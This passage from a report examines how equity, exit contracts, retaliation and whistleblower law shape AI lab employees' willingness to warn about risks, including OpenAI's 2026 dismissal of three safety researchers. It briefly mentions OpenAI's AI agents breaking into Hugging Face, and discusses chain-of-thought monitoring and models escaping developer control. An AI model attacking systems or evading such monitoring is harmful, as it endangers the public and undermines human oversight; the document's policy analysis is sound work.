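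Anthropic's listing gives former employees much more independence, because they will eventually be able to sell their shares through a broker instead of waiting for the company to arrange a sale. Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the annual results. After that, most must use trading plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. Many will have to wait 60 days between making a plan and selling, so an employee who discovers a serious problem can't quickly sell her shares and then speak. But the plans let executives discuss sensitive matters more openly with staff, which could help more people notice a problem.

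A stock market listing can also make current staff less willing to leave, because they can see every day what their unvested shares would be worth. Andrew Benson, Hill's chief executive, said Anthropic had lost very few employees and that staff understood what they could give up by leaving. He gave no figures, and Anthropic's staff may also stay because they like the work.

OpenAI's staff still depend on the share sales it arranges. In September 2026 Altman said that OpenAI would not go public until it could "make confident safety decisions", according to Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026). In June, The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering* had suggested a financial motive for delay, since Anthropic was growing faster and OpenAI was still losing money. By December OpenAI had moved the listing to the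 first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). In the August sale OpenAI was the buyer and also decided who could sell, so a former employee who had angered it had no other buyer in that sale.

### OpenAI's exit contracts

OpenAI's employment contracts required anyone who left to sign a "general release" or lose even their vested equity, which at the time consisted of rights to a share of future profits. A general release is normally a promise not to sue over past events. Staff saw the document only when they left. It also forbade them to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed, according to a report by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Willison quoted.

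A termination letter gave departing staff 60 days to sign, but Piper later reported two cases in which the documents expired after seven days, leaving people a week to find a lawyer and decide whether to risk possibly millions of dollars.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, left in April 2024 and refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement. His vested equity was reportedly worth between $1.7 million and $2 million, and he said it was about 85% of his family's net worth. Because he had not signed, he was then able to write on an internet forum that he had given up the equity.

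Piper published her first article in Vox on 17 May, days after Sutskever and Leike resigned. Altman apologised the next day, writing that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should never have been in its documents, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He also said he had not known about it, Getahun reported in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*.

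On 22 May Piper published documents that made this harder to believe. Altman had signed the founding documents of the company that held the staff's equity, which gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel former employees' equity or keep them out of share sales. His signature doesn't prove that he knew, because chief executives sometimes sign long documents without reading every clause. But staff had also received a letter containing the 60-day condition, signed by Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, and a non-disparagement agreement signed by Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer.

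The following day OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It released them from their non-disparagement agreements, except where the company had also promised not to disparage them, and removed the clause from its standard exit documents. Kokotajlo kept his equity.

A company doesn't have to carry out a threat to cancel equity against people who sign and stay quiet, so Altman's defence that OpenAI never cancelled anyone's equity matters less than it seems to. The secrecy clause also stopped former staff from warning colleagues or comparing their terms. When someone left without criticising OpenAI, outsiders couldn't tell whether they were satisfied or had signed a non-disparagement agreement.

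The contracts may not have been enforceable. A contributor to *Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex employees*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that courts generally don't let one side surprise the other with new terms or add them without giving something in return. OpenAI had offered only equity that the employee had already earned. The contributor had not seen the contracts or studied California law. An employee would have had to risk her equity to test the argument in court.

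In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements. They alleged that the company had made staff give up their right to whistleblower rewards and get its consent before giving information to federal authorities. Federal rules forbid companies to obstruct reports to the SEC. OpenAI replied that its whistleblowing policy protected employees' right to make such reports, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. The SEC has not announced any penalty.

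### Anthropic and other labs

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement agreements. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote on the forum LessWrong in July 2024 that the company had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity. He acknowledged that some of the agreements were unclear about whether signatories could mention them, and said that signatories were free to do so.

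McCandlish said Anthropic had been removing the terms since 1 June, nine days after OpenAI's reversal, so Piper's reporting probably had some influence. He also promised that Anthropic would not enforce old agreements against people who raised safety concerns, and the company added a version of that promise to its safety policy that October. A former employee with a different complaint, such as how managers treated staff, could be less sure that Anthropic would not enforce her agreement.

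Google DeepMind was slower, giving up its British lifetime clause only after Liguori revealed it in October 2026. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that the company had also held some British staff to non-compete clauses of up to a year on full pay. These clauses make it harder to resign in protest and join a more careful company, though they don't stop anyone from criticising Google. Meta and xAI are not known to have made promises like Anthropic's.

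### Coxon and Wynn-Williams

Coxon resigned from Anthropic two months before his first shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. Giving up the shares made him more credible, and Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, thought it protected him from the charge that he would make millions from the listing while preaching to others.

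How much he gave up is unknown. He still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he probably had less to fear financially than someone whose whole wealth was in Anthropic. But he also criticised OpenAI, which could have lowered the value of those shares. Under OpenAI's old contracts he might have lost them altogether, but the company is not known to have taken any action against him.

He gave up his shares but still didn't give specifics. Forlini complained that he had offered no screenshots, emails or examples that regulators could act on. He may have had none, or a confidentiality agreement may have stopped him from sharing them, because such agreements normally remain in force after a person leaves, whatever happens to their shares.

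Facebook dismissed Sarah Wynn-Williams in 2017, and she signed a severance agreement with a non-disparagement clause and an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Meta says she accepted $780,000 in return (Eslinger, 2026, *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*). When she later published her memoir, *Careless People*, Meta obtained an interim order from an arbitrator that stopped her from promoting it. Her publisher has said she faces a penalty of $50,000 for each serious breach of the agreement. At that rate, 16 breaches would cost her more than Meta says it paid her.

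In May 2026 she sat on stage at the Hay Festival in Wales without speaking, on legal advice. Her lawyers say Meta still asked the arbitrator to punish her for appearing and sent people to photograph her at public events, according to Formosa Deportiva's *La denunciante Sarah Wynn*. Berg (2026) reported in *Facebook's Ex-Policy Director Sues Meta Over Gag Order* that she sued in June, arguing among other things that she had signed the agreement under financial pressure. Meta replied that she was using the courts to sell books, in breach of the agreement, for which it had paid her generously.

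In September a federal judge ruled that she had waited too long to challenge the order, because she had taken part in the arbitration for more than a year (Atkins, 2026, *Ex-Facebook Exec Must Arbitrate Memoir Publicity Fight*). The ruling was procedural and doesn't settle whether Meta should be able to silence her. Her silence brought the book publicity, and weekly sales quadrupled after the festival. But someone thinking of criticising Meta would also notice the legal bills and the years of dispute.

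### What it costs to speak

A simple model shows why equity can discourage people even when their company is unlikely to take it away. Suppose that a person speaks when

V > p × E + C

where V is the value the person places on the good that speaking is likely to do, p is the probability of losing the equity, E is the equity at stake, and C is the career and legal cost.

For a new hire, E might be $1 million, since Hill estimated that nearly all Anthropic staff held at least that much. For an early employee it might be $100 million, since about 600 people held more than that. Tyler Shultz's parents spent more than $400,000 on his defence against Theranos, so C can be $400,000 for both employees, leaving out lost earnings.

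| Chance of losing the equity | Cost to the new hire | Cost to the early employee |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $900,000 | $50.4 million |
| 5% | $450,000 | $5.4 million |
| 0.5% | $405,000 | $900,000 |

An early employee who sees a one-in-200 chance of losing her equity faces the same expected cost as a new hire who sees an even chance. If the early employee thinks her warning has only a 1% chance of preventing the harm, she would have to value preventing it at $90 million for the warning to be worth the expected cost, or at $540 million if she saw a 5% chance of losing the equity. Early employees often know the most about how a company works, so the people best placed to give a warning may also have the most to lose.

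Employees who left OpenAI and criticised it would have had little reason to fear for their vested equity if not for the company's exit contracts. Anyone who refused to sign had to assume she would lose her equity, and the secrecy clause kept her from learning whether OpenAI had ever carried out the threat. Kokotajlo expected to lose his, so he was apparently willing to give up about $2 million to remain free to speak. He turned out to be wrong about the risk, but he had to decide before he could know that.

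The model leaves out a cost to employees who own shares, which they bear even if nobody retaliates. If a warning reduces the share price by 10%, the early employee loses $10 million and the new hire loses $100,000. OpenAI's and Anthropic's promises not to punish critics can't remove this cost. It may explain why some employees stay silent when outsiders would assume they were afraid. However, employees who expect a scandal to come out anyway have a reason to report it before it grows.

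### Objections

People can also become freer to speak after selling shares, which the model doesn't account for because it treats every dollar alike. Suppose an OpenAI employee sold $30 million of shares in 2025 and kept another $70 million worth. If she lost all the remaining shares, she would still have 30% of her wealth and could live very comfortably. Kokotajlo risked about one thirty-fifth as much money but would have kept only 15% of his wealth, so his sacrifice was arguably greater. Each large share sale probably makes some staff more willing to take risks.

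It is hard to tell whether selling shares has freed employees to speak out. More OpenAI staff signed public warnings in 2026 than in 2024, after two large share sales, but by then the company's agents had also broken into Hugging Face, which could explain the increase. The October 2025 sale excluded people who had held their shares for less than two years, so it could not have freed newer staff. Equity also does not always keep people quiet. Hubinger and Marks agreed with Coxon in public two months before Anthropic listed, although they presumably owned shares in it. But Anthropic's leaders were already warning about the same danger, so the two had less reason to expect punishment than an employee accusing those leaders of misconduct would.

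Labs also have legitimate secrets, including the trade secrets that signatories of *A Right to Warn* agreed to protect. A description of how to bypass a model's safeguards could help criminals. It is harder to decide whether a failed safety test should stay secret, because the result may reveal what the model can do as well as how the lab's managers behaved. An employee who publishes it may misjudge the danger.

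The need to protect trade secrets is a good argument for confidentiality agreements, but not for OpenAI's old ban on criticism. A former employee can say that a company takes too many risks without revealing how it trains its models. Companies can more reasonably defend non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements, where a departing employee accepts extra money and both sides avoid a public quarrel. Meta made this kind of agreement with Wynn-Williams, whereas OpenAI threatened to withhold equity that people had already earned. A severance agreement is fairer to the employee, but it leaves the public just as uninformed, and she may sign it years before she knows what she will want to say.

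The cases of Kokotajlo and Coxon show that some people will give up a lot of money to be free to speak. They don't show how common this is, because people who accept such terms often can't talk about them. OpenAI has not published how many former employees signed its exit agreement before May 2024.

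## Retaliation and its effect on those who remain

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers on 1 October 2026. They say it punished them for pressing safety concerns and working with outsiders, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. Retaliation means punishing someone for raising a concern, for example by dismissing them, demoting them or threatening to sue. It may also have a chilling effect, in which many other employees see what happened and keep their own concerns to themselves.

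### Why retaliation is hard to prove

Outsiders can often see that an employee criticised her managers and later lost her job. To prove retaliation, she also has to show that the criticism was the reason, and managers seldom write that down. They can usually point to a real rule she broke, because many employees break minor rules, for example by sending a file to a personal account, and their managers ignore it.

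Suppose that 600 of a lab's 1,000 employees discuss work on an app the company hasn't approved. Managers examine the phones of ten critics, find the app on six and dismiss those employees. Every dismissal letter accurately describes a broken rule. The other 594 employees who broke it keep their jobs, which is the sign of retaliation, but only the company could find that out, and it has no reason to look.

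OpenAI has made a similar complaint about Apple, which accused it of stealing trade secrets. According to Entrevue's *OpenAI vs. Apple*, OpenAI alleged in a November 2026 counterclaim that Apple encourages staff to keep work files in personal accounts and then threatens those who leave with accusations of theft.

An honest leak investigation can also look like retaliation. The company will start with people who knew the secret and talked to outsiders. At an AI lab, these are often safety researchers, who are also among the most likely to criticise its leaders.

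### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

In 2020 Gebru, who led Google's AI ethics team with Mitchell, co-wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, such as their energy use and the biases they absorb from training text. Managers told her to withdraw it or remove the names of the Google authors. She asked who had objected and why, and said she would agree on a date to leave if Google would not meet her conditions. She also complained to an internal group that Google's diversity efforts were achieving nothing. On 2 December a manager told her Google accepted her resignation immediately, citing her message to the group. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

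Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, wrote that Timnit Gebru had sent her paper on large language models for review a day before its deadline, when reviewers needed two weeks, and that it ignored relevant recent work. Her colleagues replied that authors often gave as little notice. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that reviewers had checked his own papers for sensitive material but never for how well they covered earlier research. If they were right, Google enforced its review rules selectively, against a paper that criticised a technology central to its business. Google could answer that such a paper needed a more careful review.

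Mitchell then used a script to search her work emails for evidence that Google had treated Gebru unfairly. Google locked Mitchell's account in January 2021 and dismissed her the next month, saying that she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. An employee who suspects unfair treatment needs documents to prove it, but collecting them may break a confidentiality rule and give her employer a reason to dismiss her. Google changed its procedures for departures and research reviews, but did not publish the findings of its inquiry into Gebru's case.

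### Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its Superalignment team, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, he replied that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. That June he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had checked the document for sensitive material and that colleagues often asked outsiders for this kind of feedback.

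Aschenbrenner blamed his dismissal on a memo he wrote in 2023, which warned that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its technology. He had sent it to some of the directors after a security incident. He said that OpenAI gave him a formal warning for doing so, and later told him the memo was why it was dismissing him over the document instead of warning him again. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his departure. In July 2024, the New York Times reported that a hacker had got into an internal OpenAI forum in early 2023. Aschenbrenner therefore had good reason to worry about security, but that doesn't settle why OpenAI dismissed him.

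### The campaign for readable reasoning

Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, the researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, had been trying to preserve one of the few ways to see what an AI system is doing. Since late 2024 OpenAI and its rivals have built reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Safety staff can read this text, called the chain of thought, for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper arguing that labs should keep the chain of thought readable. Its co-authors included Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

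In the summer of 2026, staff at several labs discussed designs that could reason for longer while writing down less. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid them. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel that included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written their own version, which he discussed with a director and a senior executive. According to the Wall Street Journal's account, published in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Balesni said he had OpenAI's permission to discuss this version with Greenblatt, and removed company secrets before sending it.

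Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had let in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. METR had contracted Greenblatt to help analyse the records, so Korbak's job required him to talk to Greenblatt. They used OpenAI's internal messaging system and Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Korbak told colleagues he was worried that METR would get too little access, while OpenAI said that its vice-president for safety research wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property.

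### The leak inquiry

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI told employees it was looking for the source. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. Some of those chats were set to delete messages automatically.

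About a week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. The reasons they say they received differ:

| Researcher | Reason given, by the researcher's account | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He had communicated with METR through unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | He had spoken too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission and had removed the secrets |
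| Wang | She had repeatedly opened an executive's email | She had once needed access for recruiting, had asked OpenAI to remove it, and opened one sensitive message by accident |

Korbak said nobody had told him which messages were at fault and that he had received nothing in writing, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. Korbak and Balesni also said that OpenAI's leaders had cited their use of disappearing messages, which Korbak called a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. Because the messages had been deleted, OpenAI could not check them for leaks, and the researchers could not use them to show that there had been none.

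On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied being The Information's source and argued that the article had undermined their own talks with other companies. They said that OpenAI was still writing its rules for working with outsiders during the Hugging Face investigation, and that conduct it had treated as normal a month earlier had suddenly become grounds for dismissal. They asked OpenAI to embed outside auditors as it had promised, keep its models' reasoning readable, and set out clearly how staff may work with outside organisations.

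OpenAI replied the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It said the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to the US public radio network NPR, a research leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

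### What is known about the dismissals

Neither side disputes that the three had campaigned for readable reasoning, that Korbak had used Signal or that Wang could open the executive's emails. They disagree about whether any of the three passed confidential information to outsiders, whether OpenAI's rules were clear, and whether OpenAI acted because of their campaign.

Wiblin thought the reasons were probably pretexts because they were weak and differed from person to person, even though OpenAI dismissed all three at the same time. He also pointed out that the company later claimed a larger breach of trust without describing it. Wang's case supports this view. A spokeswoman said the company had no problem with her access to the email itself, which leaves no public explanation of what she did wrong. The three also heard rumours that someone had shared a board-level memo, but said OpenAI had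 never raised this with them.

But one inquiry can uncover different breaches by different people, and a company might hold simultaneous meetings to keep them from warning one another. OpenAI also had reason to worry about spying, since police had arrested a man weeks earlier for allegedly bugging its meeting rooms. Anthropic, which promised METR broad access that autumn, also told staff not to share its model designs. An employer may keep quiet about the details to protect other employees or its legal position.

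Karl Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, objected that OpenAI's president had signed a commitment to outside auditing two days before the dismissals. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), Koch and two co-authors, including Alex Turner, accused OpenAI of promising to share information with evaluators and then firing people for allegedly doing so. A company can commit to outside auditing and still forbid employees to decide on their own what to show auditors. But that defence depends on OpenAI having told staff where the limits were, and Koch and his co-authors deny that it did.

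OpenAI had published no evidence against the three researchers by December 2026, and none of them is known to have sued. OpenAI later alleged a "pattern of misconduct", again without details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Someone at METR might know whether Korbak's messages were normal for such an investigation, but METR declined to comment, and METR needs OpenAI's consent to study the company's models.

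Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI on 29 October what the three employees it dismissed had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, 2026). They wanted answers by 13 November, but OpenAI is not known to have published any. California's attorney general sued the company on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The lawsuit isn't about the dismissals, but the attorney general complained that OpenAI had answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026). OpenAI said that it had been transparent. If a state with subpoena powers struggles to get documents from the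 company, three former employees will probably find it harder.

### How often employers retaliate

Studies have found very different rates of retaliation, depending largely on whom the researchers asked. The sociologists Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe (1999) surveyed American whistleblowers and found that 69% had lost their jobs or been forced to retire. Among the employees whom Dyck and his colleagues credited with exposing large frauds, 82% of those who gave their names said their employer had dismissed them, pushed them out or substantially changed their duties.

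Surveys of ordinary workers have generally found lower rates. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from US federal employees, surveyed them in 2010. About a third of those who had reported wrongdoing, and thought others knew it was them, said they had faced retaliation or threats of it. Surveys by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American nonprofit, and its predecessor found that the retaliation rate among US workers who had reported misconduct of any kind was 21% in 2013, 44% in 2017 and 79% in 2020. Retaliation is unlikely to have almost quadrupled in seven years, so much of the rise probably came from changes in the questions or in who answered them.

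Studies of known whistleblowers overstate the typical risk of retaliation, because someone who reports a problem and sees her manager fix it never becomes known as a whistleblower. Workplace surveys can understate it, because dismissed employees are no longer there to answer, and because the employees who most expect retaliation tend not to report misconduct. Suppose 100 employees see misconduct. Forty have fair managers and would face a 10% risk of retaliation for reporting it, and the other 60 have vindictive managers and would face a 60% risk. If only the 40 report it, a survey will show a retaliation rate of 10%, although the average risk across all 100 is 40%.

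Nearly all these rates are also based on employees' own beliefs about whether they faced retaliation. Some will have blamed retaliation for a demotion they would have received anyway, and others will never have learned that they missed a promotion because of retaliation.

### Why others stay silent

Fear of retaliation is only one reason employees stay silent. In 2003 the management researchers Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, and 85% remembered at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important issue with a superior. More of them worried about getting a bad reputation or damaging a relationship than about punishment. Federal employees in the 2010 survey cared more about whether their agency would act on a report than about what would happen to them.

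OpenAI's staff may have had reason to doubt that a report would change anything. The House Democrats, citing the New York Times, wrote that two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. A colleague who heard of that reply might have kept quiet even if OpenAI had never dismissed anyone.

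No known survey has asked a representative sample of AI lab staff about retaliation, so the evidence of a chilling effect at the labs comes mostly from a few people's statements. In 2024, according to Fortune, Kokotajlo described a chilling effect at OpenAI on people trying to publish research about the risks of highly capable AI. The same year, according to Whistleblower Network News, a lawyer for OpenAI whistleblowers said senators hadn't asked enough of the company to undo the chilling effect of its secrecy agreements. After the October dismissals, Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. He is a party to the dispute, and frightened colleagues were probably more likely to contact him than contented ones. But frightened employees also have good reason not to talk to reporters, so the lack of public confirmation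 is little evidence against his account.

### How one dismissal raises everyone's threshold

One dismissal can raise the thresholds of a whole workforce, so that each person waits for more colleagues to act first. Suppose that a company responds to a protest either by doing nothing or by dismissing one participant at random. Let q be the chance that it dismisses someone, n the number of colleagues who have already joined, L what an employee would lose with her job, and b the value she places on joining. Her own risk is q/(n + 1), so she joins if

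b ≥ q × L / (n + 1)

Suppose an employee would lose ten times as much from dismissal as she thinks joining a protest is worth. She will act alone if staff believe that q is 10%, but if a dismissal convinces them that q is 50%, she will wait for four others. For a colleague who would lose a hundred times what joining is worth to her, the number of others needed rises from nine to 49. If nobody is left who will act alone, the protest never starts.

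Companies are more likely to dismiss the organiser of a petition than the fortieth person to sign it, so the risk rises most for the people who would have acted first. If the company dismisses one of them, her colleagues also lose the person they were waiting to follow.

A dismissal can frighten more people when the reason for it is unclear. If OpenAI had shown that the three gave a model design to a competitor, a colleague who wanted to discuss a safety test with METR would have known that her case was different. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reported that Wang told the remaining staff they "could be next, without being told why". An employee who doesn't know what is forbidden will probably avoid things that OpenAI would have allowed.

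She also worried that staff would be too afraid to tell outside auditors what was happening. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November, but Zvi pointed out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they would have no access to its internal messaging system and that OpenAI limited whom they could speak to. All three researchers called this a retreat from Altman's promise of employee-level access. Evaluators who can read less for themselves depend more on what nervous employees will tell them.

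### When a dismissal brings support

Anger can have the opposite effect. In the example above, if anger made joining a protest worth five times as much to colleagues, the rise in b would cancel the rise in q and leave every threshold unchanged. If they were angrier still, thresholds would fall.

After Gebru's departure from Google, nearly 2,700 employees and more than 4,000 outsiders signed a letter supporting her. Pichai apologised for the doubts her departure had caused among staff, two engineers resigned over it, and her former manager, Samy Bengio, left the following spring. Gebru founded her own research institute, and her paper became one of the best-known criticisms of language models. But Google did not reinstate her, and it dismissed Mitchell after the letter.

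Aschenbrenner gained a larger audience after OpenAI dismissed him. Two months later he published *Situational Awareness*, a widely read series of essays on the future of AI, and he later ran an investment fund. A colleague who saw this might worry less about her career, though few people who lose their jobs do as well.

The three OpenAI researchers received most of their public support from outside the company. On the day the news broke, Representative Greg Casar said that OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers", and the head of a campaign group called for people to stand with rank-and-file staff, according to Common Dreams. Casar later led the House Democrats' letter and asked Altman to promise not to dismiss staff for sharing safety information. The dispute also made OpenAI publicly endorse the three researchers' recommendations, which the remaining staff can now quote. But outside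 support does less than support from colleagues to lower employees' thresholds for acting, because members of Congress don't share their risk of dismissal.

Employees who still want to object may choose a safer method. After Google fired employees over the Nimbus sit-ins, DeepMind staff still protested against military contracts, but by signing a letter rather than occupying an office.

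## Who can act on an employee's warning

An employee who is ready to risk her job still has to choose whom to tell. A director can act within hours, but may owe her seat to the person the employee suspects. An attorney general can demand the company's documents, a power that a specialist at METR lacks, but may need a specialist's help to understand them. The choice also affects the employee's legal protection, because a report that is lawful when made to one person can be a breach of contract when made to another.

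### Which reports the law protects

A protected disclosure is a report for which an employer may not lawfully punish the employee. Whether a report qualifies depends on its subject, who receives it and whether the employee had good reason to believe it. The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies, so an AI engineer has to find a law that fits her case. These were the main candidates in December 2026:

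| Law | Who can use it | Protected reports | What an employee can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Staff responsible for the risk of serious incidents | Catastrophic danger; breaches of SB 53 | Damages, legal fees, a court order against the retaliation |
| California, general law | All employees | Any suspected breach of the law | Much the same |
| New York, general law | Employees, former employees, individual contractors | Suspected breaches of the law; substantial and specific danger to the public | Her job back, lost pay, damages |
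| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Employees | Breaches of SB 315 | Remedies under the state's Whistleblower Act |
| US securities law | People who report to the SEC | Suspected securities fraud | Her job back, double the lost pay, perhaps a reward |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, former staff, and their relatives and helpers | Breaches of the EU's AI Act, among other laws | Remedies in national courts |
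| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (still a bill) | Current and former employees, contractors | Breaches of federal law; failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger | Her job back, double the lost pay |

California matters most because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters there. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, bars developers of the largest models from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic risk to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. The risk must be that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's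 control.

This protection covers only employees who are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of serious incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that this could mean anyone who works on information security or only a few members of the safety team, and that a court may have to decide. Other staff have to rely on California's general law, which protects only reports of suspected breaches of the law.

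SB 53 helps those other staff indirectly, because it made more of a lab's conduct illegal. A large developer must now publish a safety framework and follow it, and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risks. Any employee who reasonably believes the company has broken its framework can therefore report a breach of the law. The Institute for Law & AI considers this the first protection for employees who correct what their company publishes about its safety work, though it covers only corrections made to officials.

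SB 53 also makes retaliation easier to prove. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. When deciding whether to issue an order before the trial, the judge must consider whether the retaliation would discourage her colleagues from speaking up, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. The fine for retaliation is only $10,000, so a rich company has more to fear from the employee's lawsuit.

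New York's AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and lets a new office in the state's financial regulator write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law firm Davis Polk noted that the final version has no whistleblower protections. But New York's general law protects people who report a substantial and specific danger, even if no one has broken the law, and harm to one person can be enough. An engineer in a lab's New York office may therefore be better protected than a colleague in San Francisco.

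Illinois' SB 315 also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's SB 53, it requires an anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates to the employee, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents the Illinois channel as going further. The main new requirement is that large developers must pass an independent audit every year from 2028. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, lawmakers amended the state's Whistleblower Act to protect people who report breaches of the new law in good faith.

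### The federal bill and the threat to state laws

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. Under the bill, an employee could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or her employer, according to Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026). If the company punished her for it, she could complain to the Department of Labor, and sue in federal court if the department did not act. congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* adds that she could not sign these rights away.

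Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, consider the bill the strongest proposal so far, mainly because it covers dangers that are still legal. Federal employees have had similar protection for decades. The paper uses the Hugging Face attack as an example. If an OpenAI employee had foreseen the attack and warned the government, it is unclear whether any law would have protected her. SB 53 covers autonomous cyberattacks, but it would have protected her only if she had expected a billion dollars of damage or dozens of casualties.

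In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill with almost the same text as the original bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill itself by unanimous consent, which one senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported in early December that the final defence bill was due within days, so it was not yet clear whether the amendment had survived. If it has not, the sponsors will have to reintroduce their bill in January, because unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress meets.

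Congress could also weaken the state laws. In September senators negotiated a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks (Reuters, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). In return, it would have let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions, and send in government auditors. The talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). President Trump had already ordered officials in December 2025 to consider suing states over AI laws he thought excessive.

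A federal override of state AI laws could hurt whistleblowers even if it left state employment law alone. If SB 53's duties disappeared, a San Francisco engineer who found that her company had ignored its safety framework would no longer have a breach of the law to report. Such an override now looks less likely, since Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a major AI bill so that it would override only weaker state laws.

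### Securities law and the European Union

The SEC can protect an employee who reports that her company has misled investors, whether or not the company is listed. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the Dodd-Frank Act protects only people who have reported to the SEC itself. The other main federal law on this, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, protects people who complain to their managers, but it mostly covers listed companies. Anthropic's staff therefore gained protection for internal complaints about investor fraud when the company listed in November. OpenAI's staff would be safer reporting to the SEC before telling their managers.

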